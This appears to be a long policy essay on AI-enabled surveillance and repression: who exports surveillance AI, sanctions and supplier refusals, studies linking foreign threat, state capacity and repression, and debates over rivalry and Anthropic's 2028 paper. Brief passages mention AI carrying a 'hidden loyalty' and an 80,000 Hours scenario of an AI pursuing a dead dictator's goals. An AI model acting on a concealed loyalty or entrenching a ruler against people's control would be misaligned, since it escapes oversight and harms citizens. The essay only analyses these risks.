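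ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025), from an Australian think tank that receives government defence funding, reports that Chinese authorities use language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Chinese models also censor politically sensitive images, according to HRF, a human rights group. Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) reports that China is developing systems to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and that it announced a Tibetan language model in November 2025. Few police officers from the rest of China can read Tibetan, so Tibetans have had some privacy, which a model that reads the language well would end.

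### Who buys surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) uses news reports and company announcements to identify 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Among the world's 100 largest economies, China accounted for 238 deals with 83 countries, and the United States for 211 deals with 57. China was the largest exporter but made only about one in six of the sales.

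China and the United States differed more in their customers than in their number of deals. Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy. American exports showed no such bias. American companies might not disclose sales to dictators, but comparing China with all other exporters except the United States gave very similar results.

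Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. One standard deviation more unrest was associated with a roughly 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a purchase that year, an estimate at the edge of statistical significance. These countries also bought more Chinese weapons in those years, but not more surveillance AI from the United States. Established democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when they had protests.

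The countries that bought more surveillance AI during unrest later had less fair elections. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine. The economists don't claim that the technology caused the decline. A ruler determined to stay in power may well buy cameras and weapons and also rig the next election.

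Countries that received more Chinese aid were not detectably more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, as one would expect them to be if China were acting as a Cold War patron. Unlike weapon sales, Chinese construction projects did not increase during unrest. Beijing might still subsidise the exports in ways that these data don't show, but much of this trade looks like ordinary business, which better relations between Washington and Beijing would do little to stop.

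### Suppliers in 2025 and 2026

Eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on Chinese "smart city" systems, which combine cameras, control rooms and face recognition, according to research by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain (summarised in IPS, *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*, 2026). Nigeria spent the most, more than $470 million, on systems that recognise faces and number plates (Semafor, *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech*, 2026). The sellers promise that the systems will reduce crime, but Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the research, told CIVICUS that governments use them to watch their critics (*African Governments Are Using "smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, 2026).

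Chinese banks often lend the money on condition that the government buys Chinese equipment. Guinea signed a $56 million agreement in March, according to ADF Magazine. The magazine belongs to the US military's Africa Command, which has its own reasons to criticise Chinese technology, but it quotes the British research on the loans. Such loans fit with the finding that aid makes little difference, since a loan for a camera system helps to sell it however much other aid Beijing gives the country. The loans also make it harder to change supplier, because a government still owes the money if it switches the cameras off.

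Many companies from outside China also sell to these governments. An earlier study, from about 2023, found that Nigeria had spent at least $2.7 billion over a decade, or about $12 per Nigerian, on known contracts for digital surveillance of all kinds. The suppliers came from China, the United States, Israel, Australia, Britain and the European Union (Institute of Development Studies, *African nations spending 1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens*).

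Companies in democracies also helped build the system that China now exports. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that American technology companies had for years sold Chinese police much of the hardware and software behind their surveillance, including tools for predictive policing. A French company, now called Idemia, sold face recognition to Shanghai's police in 2015, according to Amnesty International. The rivalry was milder then, and the companies saw China mainly as a market.

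AI systems that democracies use at home can pose some of the same dangers as those they criticise abroad. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems, including American number-plate readers, British face-recognition vans, an Israeli military system and Xinjiang's police platform. It finds weak rules against misuse and human reviewers who fail to check the systems' output in both democracies and autocracies. When a foreign government buys such a system, the courts and newspapers there are usually less able to expose its misuse.

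Language models have made it harder to say who supplies a surveillance tool. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring protests and write promotional material for it, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026). The users also asked ChatGPT to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. OpenAI had not sold anyone a surveillance system. Its investigators thought the tool ran on Llama, a model from the American company Meta that anyone could download, so banning the accounts would not have stopped the tool from working.

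### Sanctions and export limits

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, to its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang, along with SenseTime, Megvii and several other AI companies. American companies now need a licence to sell them American technology, but the list does not stop anyone else from buying their products. Hikvision still found plenty of customers, and its revenue rose about 60 percent, from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster without the restrictions, which also encouraged Western governments to remove its cameras from official buildings.

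Sanctions did much more damage to NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the spyware Pegasus. After the United States put it on the same list in November 2021, it lost business and nearly defaulted on its debts. NSO was small and depended heavily on its reputation and Western finance, while Hikvision had an enormous market at home. The case also shows that the United States will sometimes punish a company from a friendly country, though here it had a direct interest because Pegasus had infected the phones of American diplomats in Uganda.

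Pressure on the company that makes Pegasus did not end governments' demand for spyware. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Indian officials were looking for a less notorious alternative and were prepared to spend up to $120 million. India's government has never confirmed using Pegasus.

The European Union's 2021 export rules let governments block exports of surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression. The rules apply to products designed for covert surveillance, a description that fits spyware better than visible cameras in public places. Under guidelines from 2024, face recognition can sometimes qualify, but each member state decides on its own exporters' licences. A country where a company employs hundreds of people to make the product has an incentive to interpret the rules leniently.

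### When a supplier refuses

Three of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' export data announced limits on their sales. Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to police departments, IBM refused to sell to some kinds of regime, and Google refused to sell to any government. China's exports were already biased towards autocracies before the first of these refusals, in 2018, though somewhat less so. This suggests that American refusals did not create China's market among autocracies, but it doesn't show what a particular buyer did after a company turned it down.

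Pakistan provides a clearer case, though it involves internet monitoring instead of face recognition. It installed a national filtering system in 2018 with equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine. After Sandvine left the country in 2023, China's Geedge Networks supplied a more powerful replacement, according to an Amnesty International investigation published in September 2025. Geedge became the main supplier, but the new system also used equipment from an American company and software from a French one.

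The Israeli military's Unit 8200 also seems to have had another supplier available. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud and using AI to analyse them. Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services in September, but the unit had already moved the recordings, and the Guardian's sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

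These are only a few cases, and reporters are more likely to hear about a buyer that switches suppliers than about one that gives up. Switching also takes money and time. In the ledger, surveillance AI has cut the cost of enforcement (E) to 1, and repression remains worthwhile until E rises above 2, so refusals would have to more than double the cost. That might happen if every capable supplier refused together. Rivalry makes this unlikely, because each side can expect the other to take any contract it refuses, and a company that wants permission to sell can make that argument to its government.

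Refusal is most effective when the supplier still runs the system. Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's services because they ran on Microsoft's own servers, whereas Anthropic could not switch off the models it had delivered to the Pentagon. A government that owns its cameras and downloads its models needs suppliers mainly for repairs and upgrades, which it can usually get elsewhere.

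## What cross-country data show about threat, state capacity and repression

Individual cases show foreign threats both restraining and enabling repression. Canada's government gave soldiers the vote in 1917 because it needed conscripts, while American fear of the Soviet Union helped keep Mobutu in power. Studies that follow many countries over many years can show which outcome is more common. The most useful is *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression* by Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023), which separately estimates how much foreign threats encourage and restrain repression.

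In this account, a threat encourages repression because leaders can attack opponents in the name of security while the public rallies behind them. It also restrains repression by increasing state capacity, because a threatened government raises more revenue for its defence and can then pay and supervise its police properly. Badly paid officers often extort money from civilians, and a weak government can't stop them.

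Ukraine's response to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 fits both parts of the argument. Ukrainian prosecutors had left some abuses by the security forces unpunished. The government introduced a war tax in 2015 and reformed the civil service in 2016, which gave it more control over its own officials. In 2021 it also charged Viktor Medvedchuk, a leading pro-Russian politician, with treason. Medvedchuk was a friend of Vladimir Putin, so the charge may have been a genuine security measure, but it also sidelined an opposition leader.

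### How to measure a threat

Nobody can observe the risk of attack directly, so Artabe and colleagues built a latent measure. Such a measure estimates something hidden from several things that researchers can see, much as an exam estimates a pupil's ability from answers to many questions. They used six indicators for each country and year:

- whether the country has a rival
- whether another state claims some of its territory
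- whether it lies between two rivals
- how many countries it borders
- how much its non-allied neighbours spend on their armed forces
- how long it has been since another state targeted it in a military dispute

The model gives more weight to indicators that tend to rise and fall with the others. Territorial claims get the most weight, followed by rivalry. As expected, Syria and Iraq score high and Madagascar scores low. A one-unit rise in the threat measure multiplied the odds of becoming a target in a military dispute by about six.

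The measure of repression is also latent, and combines many records of political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings. For state capacity, the study uses experts' ratings of how well each government can raise revenue. Artabe and colleagues compared each country with itself between 1980 and 2016, adjusting for democracy, income, population and civil war. The main analysis covers 2,997 country-years and leaves out the mostly rich OECD countries, because those states were already strong and many had American protection.

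### Separating the two effects

Mediation analysis splits an effect into the part that works through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Here the intermediate step is state capacity:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of threat on capacity × effect of capacity on repression)

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of threat on capacity | 0.147 | 0.023 |
| Effect of capacity on repression | −0.134 | 0.033 |
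| Indirect effect, through capacity | −0.020 | 0.006 |
| Direct effect of threat on repression | 0.311 | 0.046 |
| Total effect, estimated separately | 0.290 | 0.046 |

Multiplying 0.147 by −0.134 gives the indirect effect of −0.020. Adding that to 0.311 gives 0.291, which matches the separate estimate of 0.290 apart from rounding and a small difference in the countries and years covered.

Threat's direct effect on repression is far larger than its indirect effect through state capacity. Greater capacity offset only about 6 percent of the additional repression that came with a threat. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 0.22 to 0.40 for the direct effect and −0.03 to −0.01 for the indirect one. Even with the weakest direct effect and the strongest indirect effect in those ranges, capacity would offset only about one-seventh of the additional repression.

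The total effect of threat on repression is modest. A rise in threat of one standard deviation increased repression by 0.14 standard deviations. By the study's estimates, a one-unit rise in threat went with about as much additional repression as a fall of 0.16 on a 0-to-1 democracy index. A country's own institutions therefore matter much more than a moderate change in threat from abroad.

Earlier research on war and repression found weak or mixed results. Differences in how researchers measure threat explain this better than the two opposing effects, which Artabe and colleagues suspected were the cause. They estimated an offset of only 6 percent, which is too small to produce such results.

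### How well the result holds up

The pattern was the same with three other measures of repression, including estimated killings by governments, and with a broader measure of state capacity that covered the rule of law, public services and the quality of administration.

The size of the effect is less certain. When the study's appendix extends the analysis back to 1960, the direct effect falls to 0.125, well under half the main estimate. Artabe and colleagues start their main analysis in 1980 because earlier human rights records are patchier. But the 1960s and 1970s were also decades of intense superpower rivalry, so it would be useful to know whether the weaker effect comes from the records or the period.

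In a more worrying check, also in the appendix, Artabe and colleagues used an older measure of threat, by Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett, and found no link between threat and either capacity or repression. They argue that the older measure includes conflicts a country might start itself and tracks changes within a country poorly. Both points are fair, but the finding needs some caution because it depends on which of two reasonable measures is used.

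Mediation analysis also assumes that capacity does not affect the threat, but it might, because weakness can invite attack. Ukraine had little capacity to fight in 2014, which may be one reason Russia invaded when it did. Repression could also provoke a threat, for example if a government persecutes a minority whose relatives live across the border. The study measures its explanatory variables earlier than the outcomes they are meant to explain, which reduces these problems but does not remove them.

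Rivalry is the indicator closest to AI competition, since two states can be rivals without a shared border or a territorial claim. When tested on its own, having a rival was associated with significantly more repression and had no detectable restraining effect through capacity. This finding is weaker evidence than the main result, because rivalries often last for decades and the estimates rely only on countries whose situation changed.

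Both democracies and dictatorships became more repressive under threat, dictatorships more strongly. State capacity reduced repression in dictatorships, but its effect in democracies was too small to distinguish from zero. When Artabe and colleagues used a finer scale of democracy, countries at both extremes reacted to threats more than those in the middle. They call this puzzling and do not explain it.

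### Rivals, wars and territory

Other studies mostly agree that foreign danger increases repression, though they disagree about when. *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry* (Bak, Chávez and Rider, 2020) examined lasting rivalries, including years without fighting, and found that rivalry made governments rely more on repression and also inflamed domestic unrest. The unrest counts against the idea that a threat unites a country. Government supporters may rally while the opposition grows angrier, for instance because money for schools is going to the army. More protest then gives the ruler another reason to repress. The size of these effects varied with the political system and with how threatened leaders felt.

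Actual conflict seems to increase repression most when it puts the country in serious danger. Colton Heffington, whose 2020 study Artabe and colleagues cite, found that threatening conflicts damaged physical integrity rights and some civil rights. Heffington's measure of threat included the toll of the fighting, where it happened and how likely the country was to lose. A government that sends a few aircraft to a distant war faces much less danger than one with enemy troops near its capital, so studies that treat both the same can miss the effect.

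The effect of conflict on repression also depends on what the two sides are fighting over. In *Territorial revision and state repression*, Wright (2014) studied states that tried to take territory between 1977 and 2001. As these conflicts became deadlier, democracies became more likely to increase repression, while autocracies became less likely to. Wright suggests that voters in democracies may want the territory and turn against people who oppose the war, whereas autocracies often rely on soldiers for repression at home and can't use them while they are abroad. In a follow-up, *Revisionist Conflict and State Repression*, Wright (2020) found that the democracies relied specifically on imprisonment and torture. Autocracies were more likely to increase repression in disputes over foreign policy than in disputes over land.

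AI rivalry is mostly about foreign policy and technology, and this evidence suggests that autocracies repress more in disputes of that kind. A war over Taiwan, which China claims, would be territorial, so Wright's results might suggest some restraint from China. But surveillance AI would weaken the reason for that restraint, because cameras and software keep working at home while soldiers are away.

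A shortage of soldiers can also endanger the government itself. Kopp, Reeder and Wright, in *International Conflict Involvement, Domestic Repression, and the Escalation of Civil Conflict* (2023), argue that rebels take advantage of an army's absence. Governments that increased repression during a foreign conflict were less likely to see fighting at home escalate than those that kept repression steady or reduced it. A ruler short of soldiers therefore has reason to want a way to control the population that needs few troops, and AI is a promising one.

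### Whether threats still build stronger states

The restraining effect depends on threats making states stronger. Researchers widely accept Charles Tilly's account of how war built European states in the early modern period, but they disagree about whether war has built states since 1945. Governments can now borrow abroad instead of taxing their people, and conquest has become rare, so a weak state is less likely to disappear.

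Two studies by Cameron Thies support the theory. *War, Rivalry, and State Building in Latin America* (2005) found that foreign and domestic rivals affected states much as the theory predicts. *The political economy of state building in sub-Saharan Africa* reports a similar pattern in governments' ability to raise revenue between 1975 and 2000.

Other evidence points the other way. *Fiscal State in Africa*, which follows tax collection in 46 African polities from 1900 to 2015, finds that wars between states explain little of why some became better at it than others. Kisangani and Pickering (2014), in *Rebels, Rivals, and Post-colonial State-building*, found that states collected less tax when they faced a rival state and more when they fought rebels operating across borders. If they are right about rivals, the first number in the mediation formula is negative for this kind of threat. Multiplying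 it by −0.134 gives a positive indirect effect, so rivalry would indirectly increase repression instead of restraining it.

Dictators also have a reason to keep their own states weak. Åsblad (2022), in *Danger all Along*, studied 117 countries during their years of autocratic rule between 1960 and 2009. When neighbours' military spending rose by one standard deviation, state capacity rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was more than twice as strong in autocracies where a party, council or parliament firmly constrained the ruler as in those where one person decided everything. A dictator who rules alone may fear that capable officials will help a rival depose him, so he appoints loyal but incompetent ones, even when a neighbouring country poses a military threat.

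AI could remove that fear. Software can assess taxes or sort police reports very well without having political ambitions, as long as nobody has built a hidden loyalty into it. A dictator who would never have trusted a professional civil service might build a strong state with AI instead. This would make threats more effective at building states, but it would not make those states less repressive.

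Using data on all states from 1946 to 2007, Gibler and Miller (2014) found in *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war* that threats to a country's territory increased its government's capacity both to raise resources and to repress dissidents, so a stronger state is not necessarily a less repressive one. These threats also made civil war substantially less likely. Preventing civil war saves many lives, but part of the peace may have come from the government's greater power to crush its opponents.

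### Supervising officials or citizens

Artabe and colleagues give several reasons why a stronger state should abuse people less. Leaders who need taxes have to give some consideration to what taxpayers want, though automation could weaken this incentive. With more revenue, the government can train and monitor its police, and pay them enough that they fear losing their jobs. It can also buy weapons without cutting popular programmes, so people have less cause to protest.

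Most of these reasons explain why officials stop committing abuses that their leaders don't want. A well-paid officer has more to lose by robbing a suspect, but also by refusing an order to arrest one. AI could make supervision much better, for example by comparing detention records across a country and flagging police stations where prisoners keep getting injured. This would be very useful to a government that wants to end torture, but one that orders torture could use the same records to find officers who are too lenient.

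The best evidence about which use prevails in a dictatorship comes from China. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) starts from the premise that dictators don't know who their determined opponents are, because people hide their opinions. Dictators therefore spend money on services for everyone, which keeps moderate critics from joining those opponents. If surveillance can identify the determined opponents, arresting them and spending less on everyone else is cheaper.

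To test this, Xu used the gradual rollout of the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase, which finished in 2005, linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to present a complaint, the system alerted the local police, who could stop them. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 counties and city districts, in three waves (2008, 2010 and 2012).

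Xu compared how repression changed in places that had completed a system with how it changed elsewhere over the same years. This difference-in-differences method cancels out fixed differences between places and changes that affect the whole country. It assumes that repression would have followed parallel trends in both groups without the system, and the trends were roughly parallel before the system arrived.

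After the first phase of the Golden Shield, spending on local police, prosecutors and courts rose by 11.6 percent relative to other counties. A second method, which adjusts for the previous year's spending, gave 3.6 percent, and Xu treats the two as upper and lower limits. The central government paid for most of the project, so equipment costs alone don't explain the increase. The data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase was complete.

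For the camera phase, Xu used a database of political prisoners that records 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. Counties with the cameras detained about 0.1 more people a year than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.13 per county. Across 660 counties, that is roughly 60 additional prisoners a year. The true figure is probably higher, since human rights groups can list only the cases they hear about. With Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang excluded, where repression is heaviest, the increase was still between 0.04 and 0.11 people a year per county.

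Counties with surveillance also increased their welfare and farming budgets by less than other counties did. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and farming was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so that increase alone can't account for it. Education spending, the number of welfare centres and the number of schoolchildren did not change detectably, which doesn't fit the theory. Xu also counts lower grain production as a sign of reduced support for farmers, but towns spreading over farmland could produce the same result.

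By 2017 the number of prisoners in counties with and without the pilot cameras had converged. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. Another possibility is that the remaining counties had installed cameras too, since the pilots were meant to demonstrate the system to them.

Beraja and colleagues found that police hired fewer people after buying face recognition. This is compatible with Xu's finding that security spending rose, because the Golden Shield's first phase was mostly databases and identity checks, which gave officers more suspects to visit, as Xinjiang's platform did later. Better software may save labour once it can do more of the checking.

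Xu's study does not test the effect of rivalry, because every county in China faced the same foreign threats, but it suggests that digital capacity will not restrain a dictatorship in the way that Artabe and colleagues describe. If AI eliminated the restraining effect of capacity in their formula, the total effect of a threat would rise only from 0.291 to 0.311. If AI reversed that effect, so that capacity increased repression by as much as it had reduced it, the total would be 0.331. These changes are small because the restraining effect is weak. AI is likely to matter more through the direct effect of a threat, because it helps leaders who already want to use a foreign threat against opponents to find those opponents.

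### What the data leave out

Among the countries that lead in AI, the main analysis includes China but not the United States. The appendix examines OECD countries separately, using 567 country-years. In these countries, threats did not detectably increase state capacity, but both threats and higher capacity were associated with more repression. This is only a hint because there are so few observations, but it does not support the idea that a threatened rich country will become less repressive by strengthening its government.

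Most of the studies of threat measure physical integrity rights, so they miss critics silenced by censorship or surveillance. The direct effect could therefore be larger than estimated. The restraining effect could be smaller, because some strong states that seem to respect their citizens may have replaced beatings with monitoring.

No study isolates the effect of AI rivalry. Artabe and colleagues' data end in 2016, before AI rivalry became a major concern of governments, and their measure of threat relies heavily on borders, territory and armies. The United States and China were already rivals before they competed over AI, so a yes-or-no indicator of rivalry would not show the change. Researchers could adapt Xu's method by comparing surveillance in different countries before and after the United States restricted their access to advanced chips. But they would have to separate the effect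 of feeling threatened from the restrictions' effect on how much AI surveillance those countries could run.

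## Whether it matters who leads and how many powers compete

Most studies of foreign threats record whether a country has a rival, but not how many great powers there are or whether the strongest is a democracy. Both could change how rivalry affects people at home.

| Arrangement | Help or refuge abroad for dissidents | Foreign threat as an excuse for repression | Can a small dictator play patrons off against each other? |
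|---|---|---|---|
| World government | None | None | No |
| One dominant power | Mostly for opponents of governments it dislikes | Weak for the leader, stronger for those that fear it | Rarely |
| Two rivals | From the other side | Strong | Yes |
| Several rivals | From any of several | Strong, though the enemy may change | Yes, with more choice |

The United States came close to being a dominant power in the 1990s, and the Cold War was a contest between two rivals. Europe had several rival powers before 1914, but there has never been a world government.

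### Caplan's case against world government

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government would be the most dangerous of the four. His chapter *The totalitarian threat* is about governments that try to remake human nature, which takes far more brutality than staying in power does. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones fell or became less brutal. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after twelve years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live more normally after Mao.

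Caplan doubts that future dictators would have to fail in the same way. A totalitarian system outlives its founder only if his successors believe in it, and they may stop believing if they see that freer countries are richer. The government could shut out foreign ideas, but it would also lose foreign knowledge and fall dangerously behind its rivals. Totalitarian states that coexist with freer ones therefore have to expose potential successors to "demoralizing outside influences", as Caplan wrote on the economics website Econlib (2005). A world government would face neither problem, because there would be no other countries.

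According to Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. In the chapter he lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if it falls to one. These are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his estimate depends on the number of countries. He also fears that exaggerated alarm about global dangers will persuade countries to unite, and warns that "unification itself is the greater threat". His warning is about countries merging, whereas a treaty that let inspectors into AI laboratories would leave the number of countries unchanged.

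People harmed by a world government would also have nowhere to go, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out. But *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, calls Caplan's 5 percent estimate much too high and says more global unity might help with catastrophic risks.

Caplan's argument is weakest where it assumes that exposure to freer countries leads rulers to reform. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London, and Xi Jinping visited Iowa as a young official in 1985, but none of them became a liberal ruler. North Korea has stayed totalitarian for more than 75 years next to a much richer and freer South. Caplan told the Utilitarian Podcast that North Korea had cut out almost all external pressure and that its nuclear weapons might make the regime nearly immortal.

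AI could also remove the need for a loyal successor. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes a dictator who leaves the army and the surveillance system to an AI that keeps pursuing his goals after he dies. The AI would continue to pursue them even if other countries prospered, so rival states could no longer count on the regime's next leader losing faith. They could still defeat the regime or outgrow it.

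### Orwell's three superstates

In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), rivalry keeps tyranny going. Three totalitarian superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, fight an endless war over territory that none of them needs. None can conquer another, and the fighting never reaches their heartlands. In a passage that Caplan discusses on Econlib, Orwell writes that they prop one another up "like three sheaves of corn".

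The war uses up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable, and it keeps them frightened and obedient. Ordinary citizens of Oceania never meet foreigners, apart from prisoners of war, and are forbidden to learn their languages, so they can't discover that life is much the same abroad. The government can ignore reality because it can't lose the war, whereas governments in earlier centuries risked defeat if they did so.

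Caplan accepts only part of this. He thinks it silly to suppose that poverty keeps people obedient, and implausible that fanatical leaders would fight a nuclear war and then stop just in time. But he agrees that totalitarian governments stay in power by making people fear foreign enemies. This complicates his own argument, because a world government would have no foreign enemies. It would have to make people fear enemies at home instead, as Stalin did without difficulty.

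The three superstates in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* fail to restrain one another because all are closed and equally repressive. If one were open, its neighbours' citizens could flee there, and their rulers would have to explain why its people were freer. Today's rivals are not closed in this way, and trade alone brings millions of Chinese and Americans into contact.

AI rivalry also puts technically stagnant states at a disadvantage, whereas Orwell's superstates could safely let most science die. But Oceania still encouraged research for war and police espionage. A government could likewise compete hard in military and surveillance AI while closing off everything else.

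### Levine and Modica's outsiders

The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica have modelled when one state comes to rule its whole region. Their answer depends on outsiders, who can interfere in the region but are hard to attack in return, as England was for continental Europe. The security of a dominant state depends on a ratio:

(A + S) / (A + R)

S is the dominant state's power, R is its challenger's, and A is the strength of outsiders, who disrupt both sides equally. The lower the ratio, the more likely the dominant state is to lose territory. Suppose S is 100 and the challenger has no land yet, so R is 0. The ratio is then 21 if A is 5, 3 if A is 50, and 1.5 if A is 200, so strong outsiders cancel most of the dominant state's advantage. As A approaches zero, as it would under a world government, the ratio grows without limit. The model therefore supports Caplan's conclusion without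 relying on what successors believe.

The model in Levine and Modica's *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (2013) predicts that when outsiders are weak, the state with the most power will rule for long periods, with higher taxes and fewer checks on officials than would be best for its people. By their count, China was under a single state for 72 percent of the 2,234 years after 221 BC, and Egypt for 87 percent of 1,617 years. The main exceptions are India and continental Europe after Rome, which they attribute to invaders from central Asia and to interference by the Vikings and later the English.

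*Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) adds military technology to explain why Europe and India still developed differently. The model now has two competing societies, each with a military elite and a commercial elite. The military elite takes a great deal from the commercial elite in an extractive society and less in an inclusive one.

| Outsiders | Defence | What the model predicts in the long run |
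|---|---|---|
| Weak | Any | One extractive state rules everyone |
| Strong | Good walls, so few defenders are enough | Rival extractive states |
| Strong | Poor walls, so defence takes great effort | Rival inclusive states, if they are inclusive enough |

Merchants who keep most of their income have good reason to defend their country, but little reason to hold down a conquered neighbour, because the military elite gets the spoils. An inclusive empire therefore breaks up quickly into separate inclusive states. Levine and Modica think that cannon made this possible in Europe by knocking down walls, since the merchants' effort matters less where walls provide the defence. India had strong outsiders but not the new weapons, and in China the Mongol conquests left outsiders too weak to matter.

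The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. In the model, extractive states usually win direct fights, institutions spread by conquest rather than reform, each elite considers only its immediate gains, and outsiders can change the outcome of a war but never start one. Most importantly for repression, ordinary people have no political power, so even an "inclusive" state could jail any number of peasants.

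The model is still useful for thinking about AI because surveillance systems and autonomous weapons, like good walls, could let a small group hold power without much help. Strong rivals would then prevent any one state from ruling everyone, but the surviving states could all be extractive, much as in Orwell's novel. In 2013 Levine and Modica hoped the United States might protect competition in Eurasia as England once did in Europe. Oceans still protect well against armies, but they do not stop cyberattacks.

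### When democracies have been strongest

Levine and Modica's outsiders can have any kind of government. Two political scientists have studied whether it matters that the strongest powers are democracies.

In "Democracy, Development, and the International System" (2011), Carles Boix used records from the early nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth and found that countries became more likely to adopt democracy and keep it as they grew richer, even when he compared each country only with itself. But the effect of income depended on who dominated the international system. After 1815 the conservative monarchies of Russia, Austria and Prussia opposed liberal revolutions abroad, and in 1821 Austrian troops overthrew a constitutional government in Naples. During the Cold War the Soviet Union blocked democracy in countries that were rich enough to sustain it, such as Czechoslovakia, while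 the United States often preferred a friendly dictator to an election that the left might win. Conditions for democracy were much better after 1989, when the leading democracies had no comparable rival.

Seva Gunitsky studied sudden changes in power rather than long periods of dominance. In a 2014 article and a later book, *Aftershocks*, he linked the main waves of political change in the twentieth century to four such shocks.

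| Shock | Powers that gained | What spread |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | The United States and its democratic allies | Democracy |
| Great Depression | Nazi Germany | Fascism |
| Second World War | The United States and the Soviet Union | Democracy and communism |
| Soviet collapse | The United States | Democracy |

Gunitsky found in statistical tests that changes in the leading states' share of power helped explain these waves, even after accounting for conditions inside each country and its neighbours' influence. A rising power can impose its system by force, as the Soviet army did in Poland. It can also reward imitators with trade and aid, and its success persuades foreigners that its system works.

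Both studies support the view that a strong democracy helps people elsewhere. They also suggest that it helps most when it does not fear a rival, so the benefit comes more from winning a rivalry than from the rivalry itself. The gains can also be brief, as most of the democracies founded in Europe after 1918 had become dictatorships by 1939.

Four shocks are a small sample, and each changed far more than the balance of power. Boix and Gunitsky also study types of government, not repression, and an elected government can still watch and harass its opponents. Gunitsky's fascist wave shows that a leading power may not spread freedom, because countries copied successful states whatever their system of government.

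### Anthropic's two scenarios

Many supporters of an American lead in AI expect it to protect freedom abroad. *2028*, a policy paper the AI company Anthropic published in May 2026, makes this case by describing two possible futures.

In the first scenario, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. Democracies set the rules for AI, and Chinese companies sell mainly to a few autocracies. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's government puts them to use faster at home, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. These scenarios matter for repression because powerful AI may end authoritarian rulers' need for human enforcers.

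The paper recommends chip controls because Anthropic considers computing power the most important ingredient of advanced AI and the one China is shortest of. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese companies have made up for this by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries and training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic wants the US government to stop all three. US export controls did not cover renting when the paper appeared, but six months later, in November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented chips.

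Anthropic also concedes that a close race would make safety harder, because companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments might avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It treats this as a reason to build a bigger lead. But the same danger could be a reason for the two governments to agree on limits. Also, in Anthropic's preferred future, several American companies would still be racing one another.

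Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy, since chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. That is a good reason to check each step of the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Ding's criticism and Chinese views

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He is worried about AI surveillance but calls it "a big leap" to conclude that repression will become entrenched around the world if China keeps pace in AI. He compares this reasoning to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic, since both rest on the idea that a technology determines politics. The world also does not divide neatly into American and Chinese AI. The American company Perplexity, for example, has offered its customers a Chinese model.

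Ding also expects AI to spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls may do more harm than good by pushing China to build its own supply chain. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a military to be able to use new capabilities within weeks.

Ding's point about slow adoption applies better to whole economies than to repression. A police ministry can buy a system without waiting for thousands of businesses to reorganise, and Xinjiang's police did so years ago. Some AI capabilities also spread very quickly. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025.

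Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would improve safety. He cites a model by Stuart Armstrong and others in which adding competitors makes a race more dangerous when AI is weak but can make it safer when AI is more capable, provided each team knows only its own progress. He also warns that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

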